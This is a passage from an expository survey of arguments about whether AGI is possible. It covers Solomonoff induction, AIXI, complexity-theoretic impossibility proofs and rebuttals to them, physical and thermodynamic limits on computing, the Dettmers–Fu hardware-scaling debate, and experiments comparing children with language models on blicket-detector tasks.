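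A learner can do well where there are regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. He adds that anyone who thinks learning cannot succeed in our universe needs evidence about our universe. The theorem does support part of Deutsch's complaint about induction, since data alone never determine which of the rules that fit them a learner should prefer.

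### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The total weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (It leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of one already counted.) The factor 2^(−|p|) is the chance of typing p by tossing a coin for each bit. The learner's probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

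Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" five times and then only ones. Both fit the data perfectly. If the first is 20 bits long and the second is 45, the first has 2^25 (about 34 million) times the weight of the second, so the learner is almost certain that the next digit is 0.

If the shortest program that generates a sequence has k bits, Solomonoff's learner makes at most k mistakes on it. That program always fits the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−k), however long x becomes. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong digit, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half, which can happen at most k times before M(x) reaches that limit. A sequence with a 1,000-bit program therefore causes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the learner predicts for ever. If the source involves chance, as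 a bent coin does, the learner's probabilities approach the true ones, provided that some program can compute the true ones.

Nobody can build this learner, because finding M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, so this would require solving the halting problem. A real computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but no general method can determine how close it is.

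The guarantee assumes that a program could have generated the data, or at least their probabilities. It also depends on the choice of programming language, though this hardly matters over an infinite sequence, because an interpreter of fixed length can translate one language into another. But if the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, two versions of M may differ by a factor of 2^10,000, and they may make quite different predictions from a short sequence. Genewein and colleagues accept that this can be a practical problem and suggest that the remedy may be to train a learner on as much data as possible from sources people care about.

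### Legg's theorem on complex predictors

No computable predictor can equal Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor p, there is a program that runs p and, at each step, prints the opposite of the digit p predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, but p gets every digit wrong. The program is only slightly longer than p, because it adds just a short instruction to reverse its predictions.

In 2006 Shane Legg used this construction to prove a more general result. Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and that the complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest program. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then the sequence that contradicts p must have a complexity greater than n. It follows that

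K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p, and c is the fixed cost of the instruction to contradict it. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity must therefore be complex itself. Legg also proved that any given formal system has a value of n beyond which it cannot prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even when the predictor is.

The theorem rules out a short, computable program that learns everything, but it allows for a short program that learns nearly everything people care about, because the sequence that p fails on is constructed only to make p fail. The required complexity is also easy to reach. A network with a hundred billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each could have a complexity of up to 1.6 trillion bits. Most of that would come from its training data, so the program that trains it can be short. A network that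 complex would not be too simple to learn complex sequences, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would learn any of them.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, that uses the same weights to decide what to do. At each step it looks for the plan π with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−|q|) · V(π, q)

Here q ranges over every program that would have produced AIXI's observations and rewards so far, given its actions. A plan π specifies a response to every possible observation, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect, up to some fixed time, if q generated the remaining observations and rewards. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, discards the programs that wrongly predicted the resulting observation and reward, and chooses again.

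This makes AIXI explore when exploring raises its expected total reward, without a separate rule that rewards curiosity. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, and an untried lever has a 10% chance of always giving 5 and a 90% chance of always giving nothing. With one pull left, the untried lever would give 0.5 on average, so AIXI pulls the familiar one. With twenty pulls left, the familiar lever would give a total of 20. Trying the other lever first, and going back if it gives nothing, would give 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 19 = 27.1 on average, so AIXI tries it.

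The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is an average of the same kind, taken before the agent has any experience. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but Genewein and colleagues stress that it is optimal only on average. In one world the left door may lead to a reward and the right door to a locked, empty room, while in another the doors are reversed. An agent that must choose with no clue which world it is in cannot do its best in both. A specialised system may also outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests. The measure avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it gives simple tasks more weight than complex ones, and someone who did not expect the world to be simple would have no reason to use those weights.

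Neither AIXI nor the measure can be computed, because both depend on Solomonoff's weights, which are themselves uncomputable. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but crude versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily.

### How researchers apply the theory to present systems

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place AIXI at the top of a scale, above people, AGI and superintelligence. AIXI's guarantees cover every computable environment, including changing and non-ergodic ones, so the lack of ergodicity that Landgrebe and Smith cite is no obstacle to an ideal learner. But nobody can build AIXI, and its guarantees do not establish what a buildable machine can achieve.

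Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection with language models, because predicting and compressing are closely related. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, a suitable code can record it in one bit, while a word with a probability of 1/1024 takes ten bits. Training that improves a model's predictions therefore shortens the code for the text. Solomonoff's learner is the ideal limit of this process, since it gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data. They cite work suggesting that a predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning added.

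From this, Genewein and colleagues argue that present methods could perhaps go well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The theory also does not provide an efficient way to find good predictors. They write that simply adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, and that progress comes from better biases and shortcuts. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine.

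Another defect of AIXI as a model of real agents is that it cannot consider any world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this by letting agents reason about worlds that contain agents of their own kind.

### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

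The results so far rule out hardly anything between human ability and the uncomputable ideal. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so that a program for it exists, but claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any practical amount of time. In their view, any system engineers build in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks like a mind only until someone tests it rigorously.

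They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example is a pair: a situation s, which is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour that a person might show in it. For each situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours, within a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

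Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of a random guess. For example, if 4 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, this rate is about 0.4%. The extra amount ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. She needs to succeed only with some modest probability. Her data contain no errors, she can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

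The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string labeled 0 or 1, and the task is to determine which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

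The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that always solves her problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run her method on the examples several times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will very probably find one that does better than chance. If no program beats chance, it cannot find one.
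5. The best test score therefore reveals which case is true, so Perfect-vs-Chance has a fast solution after all. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers must face an even harder problem, because the hypothetical engineer in the proof has so many advantages. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and to any attempt to build a mind by learning the parts separately and combining them.

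### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the argument, from the distribution of human behaviour at the start to any distribution that an efficient program can sample from in the proof. The second step is valid only if Dr. Ingenia's method works on all such distributions, but an engineer who wants to imitate people only needs a method that works on data from people.

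The proof would work equally well if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the labels in ImageNet, a standard set of images. It would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, though networks have done so since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

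The proof does show that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method learns every distribution of this kind. This is not new, since researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. Suppose someone encrypts each string with a secret key and uses one digit of the result as its label. A computer can produce such examples quickly, but if the encryption is good, nobody can learn to predict the labels from them. Human conversation and chess have far more structure than this, so the general result does not show that they are hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of inferring that they are to claiming that a particular logic puzzle is intractable because it belongs to a class that is intractable in general.

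Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out encryption algorithms with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the encrypted labels. But the task may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, a learner's failure shows little about ordinary thought. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learner has a bias suited to it. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

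Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The closest they come to an answer is to emphasize the condition that an efficient process must be able to generate D, as a brain presumably can. Guerzhoy responds that this still allows distributions full of gibberish that no person would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition", but the proof depends on such a connection. The objection therefore seems decisive against the proof, though its conclusion may still be true.

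Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour, and an AGI could also learn in other ways.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from our own origins. Proofs like this one assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If producing beings with language were intractable for any physical process, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that the task is intractable. However, evolution had billions of years and enormous populations, so the task could be feasible for nature and still exceed any company's budget.

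In the same paper, Guerzhoy finds that many doubts about language models are really claims about learning. For example, Yann LeCun has argued that a machine needs an internal model of how the world works. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether training on text produces one. In his case studies, Guerzhoy found no proof that it cannot.

### Whether anyone can verify general intelligence

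The Legg–Hutter measure fixes the weight of every task in advance. Majumdar argues that a claim to have built an AGI has no definite meaning unless it does something similar. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution μ over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent must satisfy nine conditions, such as learning quickly, transferring what it has learned, combining skills and judging its own chances of success. The condition for breadth is

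P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

which means that on tasks drawn from μ, the agent reaches the pass mark θ except in a fraction δ of cases.

Majumdar proves that the same agent can be an AGI relative to one distribution of tasks but not another. The simple proof compares a distribution that puts all the weight on a task the agent does well with one that puts it all on a task the agent does badly. The same is true of people, since someone who passes every exam in English may fail the same exams in Finnish.

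He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent stop being an AGI, but his theorem shows less. It mixes into the distribution a proportion η of a task at which the agent fails, and it requires η to be larger than δ. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the failure limit. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, the added task must make up a little over 4% of the new mixture before the agent fails the condition.

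In another theorem, Majumdar concludes that no procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that an AGI cannot do so either. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, an agent that first runs some program H and then behaves like an AGI is an AGI only if H stops. A perfect test for AGI would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve it.

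But his definition includes a budget, and Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever. If every task has a time limit, an examiner can run the agent until the limit and check whether it has finished. If the list of tasks is finite, she could in principle run them all, though this might take far too long. Even if the list is infinite, she could approximate the agent's success rate to any precision, provided a program can compute the probability of each task. She would be unable to determine whether the agent meets the breadth condition only if its success rate exactly equalled the required rate. His proof therefore does not establish undecidability for agents with a fixed budget.

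The theorem holds for programs without a time limit, but it rules out only a test that works for every program. An examiner can still test a particular machine by drawing tasks at random and counting the failures. If the machine passes 300 in a row, its failure rate is very probably below 1%, because a machine that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. This result applies to the distribution from which the examiner drew the tasks, so it may be a poor guide to how the machine will do on other kinds of tasks.

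Majumdar infers that a machine could not reliably improve itself by certifying that each new version is an AGI. It could still test each version on a sample of tasks and keep the better one, as engineers do now. He also calls it a category error to forecast when AGI will arrive, because such forecasts refer to no particular tasks. Forecasters can answer this objection by listing the tasks.

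## Physical limits on computing, and how near they are

Majumdar's definition of AGI gives the machine a fixed budget of time, memory and other resources. Physics limits how large that budget can be, because a computer takes up space, needs energy and gives off heat. Some of these limits apply to any computer, whatever it is made of, but today's computers are much closer to the limits that come from how engineers build and power chips.

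### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

Here Q is the heat, T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. At that rate, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, would be enough to erase more than 40 billion gigabytes.

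The limit exists because the laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it was 0 or 1 before must therefore remain somewhere. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that unless this information moves to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

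An operation that loses no information can dissipate less energy than this. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, but Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information.

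*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy. It attributes the excess partly to the size of the components and partly to memory circuits that waste energy.

### Reversible computing

A computer that never erases anything can avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasure. Such a computer can use the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The first two bits don't change, so applying the gate again restores all three. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be built from reversible operations like this one.

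Suppose a program takes a trillion steps to produce a 1,000-bit answer, and an ordinary computer erases one bit at every step. Even at Landauer's limit, the computer gives off 2.9 × 10^−9 joules of heat. A reversible computer keeps a record of every step, copies the answer into 1,000 blank bits, and then runs all its steps backwards, which clears the record without erasing it. Erasing the 1,000 answer bits for reuse gives off at least 2.9 × 10^−18 joules, a billion times less.

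This simple method doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory for a trillion-bit record. The machine must also run slowly, because a physical process gives off no heat only if it takes unlimited time. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, add that blank memory is a resource that someone has to prepare. An analysis that leaves out this preparation can make a machine seem to learn without using any resources.

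Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, nevertheless derives a minimum energy for intelligence. He assumes that a system's score I on a set of tasks is at most α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, so that

E ≥ (k_B T ln 2 / α) · I

Perrier reasons that planning merges many imagined futures into one decision, and that an agent has to overwrite old memories. But a reversible computer could run the same planning program and then undo the intermediate steps, so the task alone does not determine how much the machine must erase. Nobody knows the value of α, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far his approach generalises. His formula therefore gives no figure for the energy an AGI would need.

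### The limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. A system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs a time of at least

t ≥ h/(4E)

to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it was in, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A system can swap between two states at this rate, but it can pass through a long series of different states only half as fast. Using the slower rate, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, calculate that adding one joule to a computer can never speed it up by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. The computer need not use up that joule, since the limit depends on the energy it contains.

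Lloyd applied the limit to a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², it contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most 4E/h, or about 5.4 × 10^50, operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. Ordinary laptops are much slower because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Reaching the limit would require almost complete control over every particle in the machine, and Lloyd does not claim that anyone will ever achieve this.

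Gravity may lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it about a thousand times lower for a machine that does many things at once, and about a billion times lower for one that does one step at a time. The one-step-at-a-time machine could still perform more than 10^41 operations a second.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

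I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. (The limit given earlier for a 20-centimetre sphere depends only on surface area. The Bekenstein bound is lower for anything less dense than a black hole, because it also takes account of the energy inside.) Lloyd's machine could actually use far less, about 10^31 bits. The large network described earlier, with its 1.6 trillion bits, would take up a tiny fraction of that.

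### Chips compared with a brain

In a worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi assume that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, perform 2.5 × 10^11 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) per joule. Each operation then uses 4 × 10^−12 joules, about 1.4 billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. That ratio overstates the waste, because multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, the chip would use about 1.4 million times the minimum. Newer chips do more work per joule, but even a chip ten times as efficient would be far from the limit.

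A human brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, we also need to know how many operations it performs each second, and there is no agreed way to count them. One way is to count the signals that cross the connections between neurons. If there are 10^14 or 10^15 connections and each carries about one signal a second, the brain performs 10^14 or 10^15 operations a second by this count. Counting the chemical events inside each neuron would give a much larger number, but a more efficient program that produced the same behaviour might need far fewer operations. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the number chosen.

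| Assumed operations per second | Brain's energy per operation | Multiple of Landauer's cost | Brain's efficiency relative to the chip | Power the chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^−12 J | 700 million | 2 times | 40 W |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^−14 J | 7 million | 200 times | 4 kW |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^−16 J | 70,000 | 20,000 times | 400 kW |

The brain may therefore be barely more efficient than a GPU, or thousands of times more efficient. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that matched the brain's operations would cost less than half a cent an hour in the first row and $40 an hour in the last. Even at $40 an hour, a company could afford to run at least one such machine, though a person might be cheaper.

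### What comparisons of energy can mean

Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such comparisons mean little unless people say exactly what they are counting. The energy might be only what the chip draws, or include cooling, idle time and training. "Operations" may also be the wrong thing to count. They propose measuring how many bits of information a system learns and retains about its surroundings per joule, and separately how much control per joule it has over what happens to it. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, for example, has three bits of control.

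Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate the measure of learning with two language models from the Pythia family, which have 410 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. The smaller model encodes a test text at 3.44 bits per token, and the larger one at 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. They estimate that it took an extra 4.4 × 10^9 joules to train, so it gained about 0.1 bits per extra joule. Landauer's limit would allow 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

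This result depends heavily on the length of the test. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, the same two models would score one bit per joule. The figure can rank systems that take the same test under the same rules, but it does not measure intelligence in general.

Comparing a brain's learning with a model's is harder still. By the same method, training the larger Pythia model took about 2 megawatt-hours, while a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. But in those years a person learns to see, walk and cook as well as to read. The brain's figure also leaves out the energy used in the evolution that shaped it. In the model's favor, engineers can copy it as often as they like once it is trained, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

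### Dettmers's argument that hardware gains are ending

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run in less memory. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that people who expect AGI treat computing as abstract and forget the hardware.

His first reason is the difficulty of moving data. A chip must bring two numbers to the same place before it can combine them, and Dettmers says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. He gives the example of caches, the small memories built into a processor, where the larger ones use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because the data have further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make memory cheaper, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says that a manufacturer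 could easily make a chip capable of 10^19 operations a second, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to use that speed.

Dettmers also argues that GPUs stopped improving meaningfully in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that manufacturers can make only once, such as adding faster memory and circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. Manufacturers also shortened the format for storing numbers to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so there is little room to shorten numbers further. Dettmers expected improvements in connecting chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

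His third claim is that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Takahashi and Hayashi use a formula of the kind that researchers have fitted to language models:

ℓ(C) = ℓ_∞ + aC^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, ℓ is the model's prediction error, ℓ_∞ is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes about 11% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times as much computing. Dettmers writes that rapidly improving GPUs used to offset this growth in the computing required. He thinks they no longer do, so he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further gains became physically infeasible.

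The formula supports his claim about prediction error, but even a small reduction in error can matter a great deal if it lets a model complete a proof it previously got wrong. His own work also shows that some progress needs hardly any extra computing. In 2024 he took a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers that solved practically none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions it was trying to look up, so he had a program substitute the closest real name, which raised its score to 7%. Ensuring that it finished its commands properly raised the score to 14%. Similar changes brought it to 24%, almost level with the score of the much better-known GPT-4o at the time.

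Dettmers could reply that such easy fixes soon run out. But he also writes that research and better software may matter more than scale, which would make expensive data centres a liability. If he is right about that, progress would continue even after scaling ends.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu published a reply the same month, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is in charge of kernels, the programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations, at Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so benefits if customers believe that more of it will pay off. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than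 100,000 of the newest chips could produce.

According to Fu's figures, software can still get much more out of existing chips. But even raising the use of chips' capacity in training from 20% to 100%, which no real program reaches, would only multiply the available computing by five. If each equal step of progress takes ten times as much computing, that is about 70% of one step. Chips are also idle partly because they are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. There is more to gain in running models, where going from 5% to 50% would cut the cost of each answer by a factor of ten. These gains would make AI cheaper and postpone the limit Dettmers predicts, but not remove it.

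Dettmers and Fu disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. They appeared together in January 2026 on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu thought AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming there is, and Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

Dettmers had also suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, with no meaningful improvement in later models. No plateau was visible by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that another of its models had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. His forecast about scaling is harder to judge, because the second year it covers runs until December 2027 and these results do not show how much of the improvement came from hardware. Testing his claim about GPUs would require comparing the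 cost of the same calculation, at the same precision, on successive generations of chips.

If chips stop improving, companies can compensate by building larger data centres, but only for a while. If each operation still takes the same energy, ten times as much computing needs ten times as much power. After three tenfold increases, a data centre that drew one gigawatt would need a thousand, more than a quarter of all the electricity the world generates. Electricity supply could begin to limit computing within years if demand for computing keeps growing exponentially and chips do not become more efficient.

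### Whether physics rules out AGI

None of the fundamental physical limits on computing rules out general intelligence, because human brains obey all of them and run on 20 watts. Anyone who argues from physics that AGI is impossible must explain what brains can do that no machine could.

In an online comment from his time as a doctoral student, Tim Dettmers argued that conventional computers will never fit as much computing into a given space as a brain does, because silicon packed that densely would overheat and manufacturers could not make it reliably. This may be true of silicon, but an AGI does not have to be as small as a brain. A machine that fills a building has to move data much further, which takes time and energy, but its signals travel through wires and optical fibres far faster than nerve impulses travel through a brain.

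He also argues in the essay that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a fetus with a larger brain as well as her own brain. If so, this limits the intelligence that evolution could produce through human pregnancy, but not the intelligence of a machine that gets its energy from a power station.

Dettmers's conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will have little impact because data about the physical world are too expensive to collect and jobs such as unloading a dishwasher are hardly worth automating. These reasons might stop companies from building such robots, but they don't show that the robots are impossible to build, and they have little bearing on a machine that does only intellectual work.

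His argument is strongest as a warning that companies may not be able to reach AGI just by making present systems larger. How much that would matter depends partly on how much computing a brain does. If it performs the equivalent of 10^17 operations a second, a machine that needed as many would be expensive to run on today's chips, and would stay expensive if hardware stopped improving. If 10^13 is enough, today's chips are already fast enough and only the program is missing.

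## Experiments comparing children with machines

Children may offer clues about the missing program, since within a few years they learn to talk, use tools and work out how things behave. Gopnik and her colleagues have given children and machines the same problems, and she argues from the results that large language models lack something young children have.

### Gopnik's account of how children learn

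Gopnik thinks that children learn much as scientists do. They use the light that reaches their eyes and the sound that reaches their ears to work out that the world contains people and objects, and what causes what. They form causal theories, act in ways that test them, and revise them when the results are surprising. Turing's child machine would have learned mainly from a teacher, whereas the children Gopnik describes also carry out their own experiments. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a December 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He gets hardly any avocado into his mouth, but by banging, lifting and turning things over, he is finding out what he can do with a spoon.

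She also thinks that young children consider a wider range of ideas than adults do. She compares them to simulated annealing, a method that computers use to find a good solution among many. The program starts "hot", making large random changes, and gradually "cools" until it makes only small improvements. If it started cold, it would stop at the first solution that no small change could improve, even if a much better one existed elsewhere. Four-year-olds are like the hot stage, and adults are cooler. Scientists have to be both hot and cool, because they need unlikely ideas and also have to win grants to test them.

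In Bayesian terms, adults have stronger prior beliefs. Suppose a machine that needs two blocks at once is ten times as likely to produce some evidence as a machine that needs only one. A child who had thought the two kinds of machine equally likely would now give the two-block kind a probability of 91%. An adult who had given it only 1% would now give it about 9%. The adult's prior is reasonable, since most of the machines she has used need only one switch, but it will make her slower to recognise an unusual one.

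Gopnik doubts that general intelligence exists, because the abilities people group under that name can conflict. She expects, for example, that someone who pays more attention to new evidence will do worse on an IQ test. Her view doesn't rule out AGI. A machine that could do the full range of intellectual work would need to explore as well as pursue goals efficiently, whether or not these are one ability.

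### The blicket detector

In 2000, Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter calls those blocks blickets, and children have to find out which ones they are. They can't just repeat what they have heard from adults, because the word and the machine are both new to them.

The box can follow different kinds of rule, such as an OR rule, where any one blicket turns it on, or an AND rule, where it needs all the blickets at once. Psychologists call a belief about the kind of rule an overhypothesis, because it narrows down the hypotheses about particular blocks.

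In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues used the box to compare children with adults. The procedure was roughly as follows.

1. The experimenter puts three blocks on the box one at a time, and nothing happens. She then tries them in pairs, and only one pair lights it up. This suggests an AND rule.
2. She brings out new blocks. One of them, D, does nothing by itself, even when she tries it several times. D and another block, F, light the box together.
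3. She asks which of the new blocks are blickets.

Under an OR rule, only F is a blicket, because D does nothing by itself, but under an AND rule both D and F are. The tests with the new blocks fit either rule, so the answer depends on whether the learner applies what the first three blocks suggested. Preschool children readily inferred the AND rule, whereas adults tended to assume an OR rule.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, suspected that adults had done badly partly because they could only watch. They built an online version with four objects, some of which were "nexioms", and recruited 306 adults. One third chose their own tests, another third watched someone else's tests, and the rest proposed tests but saw only the results of someone else's. With an AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared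 with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing their own results.

Adults can therefore often find an AND rule when they test their own ideas. Samiei and colleagues, who include Gopnik, now think children and adults differ in how strongly they rely on familiar assumptions and how willing they are to revise them, not in their basic ability to reason about causes. But they tested no children, so their study doesn't show whether children would still do better than adults who choose their own tests.

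An AND rule takes longer to find than an OR rule, even for a perfectly logical learner. Suppose she knows that exactly two of the four blocks are blickets. With six possible pairs and two possible rules, she starts with twelve hypotheses. If the first block she tries lights the box alone, only three hypotheses remain, and she has gained log₂(12/3) = 2 bits of information. If it does nothing, nine remain, and she has gained only about 0.4 bits. Under an OR rule, she can find the blickets by testing at most three blocks one at a time. Under an AND rule, after those three tests fail she knows only that she needs a pair, and finding it may take three more tests. Adults who chose their own tests averaged 9.6 tests with an AND rule and 6.4 with an OR rule.

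### Language models on blicket tasks

Early language models could solve only the simplest blicket problems. In an example from *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), object A turned a machine on and object B did not, and GPT-3 correctly answered that only A was a blicket. Harder versions used a virtual detector that could follow either rule. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), children first saw training examples, which revealed the possible kinds of rule to only some of them. All the children could then experiment freely with a new detector and three new objects.

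Even four-year-olds worked out which objects were blickets. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, report that researchers then described the children's tests in words to several language models, including versions of GPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and that the models struggled to identify the blickets. The comparison was not quite fair, because the children had chosen the tests themselves and the models only received descriptions of them. Samiei and colleagues later found that adults also do worse with tests someone else has chosen.

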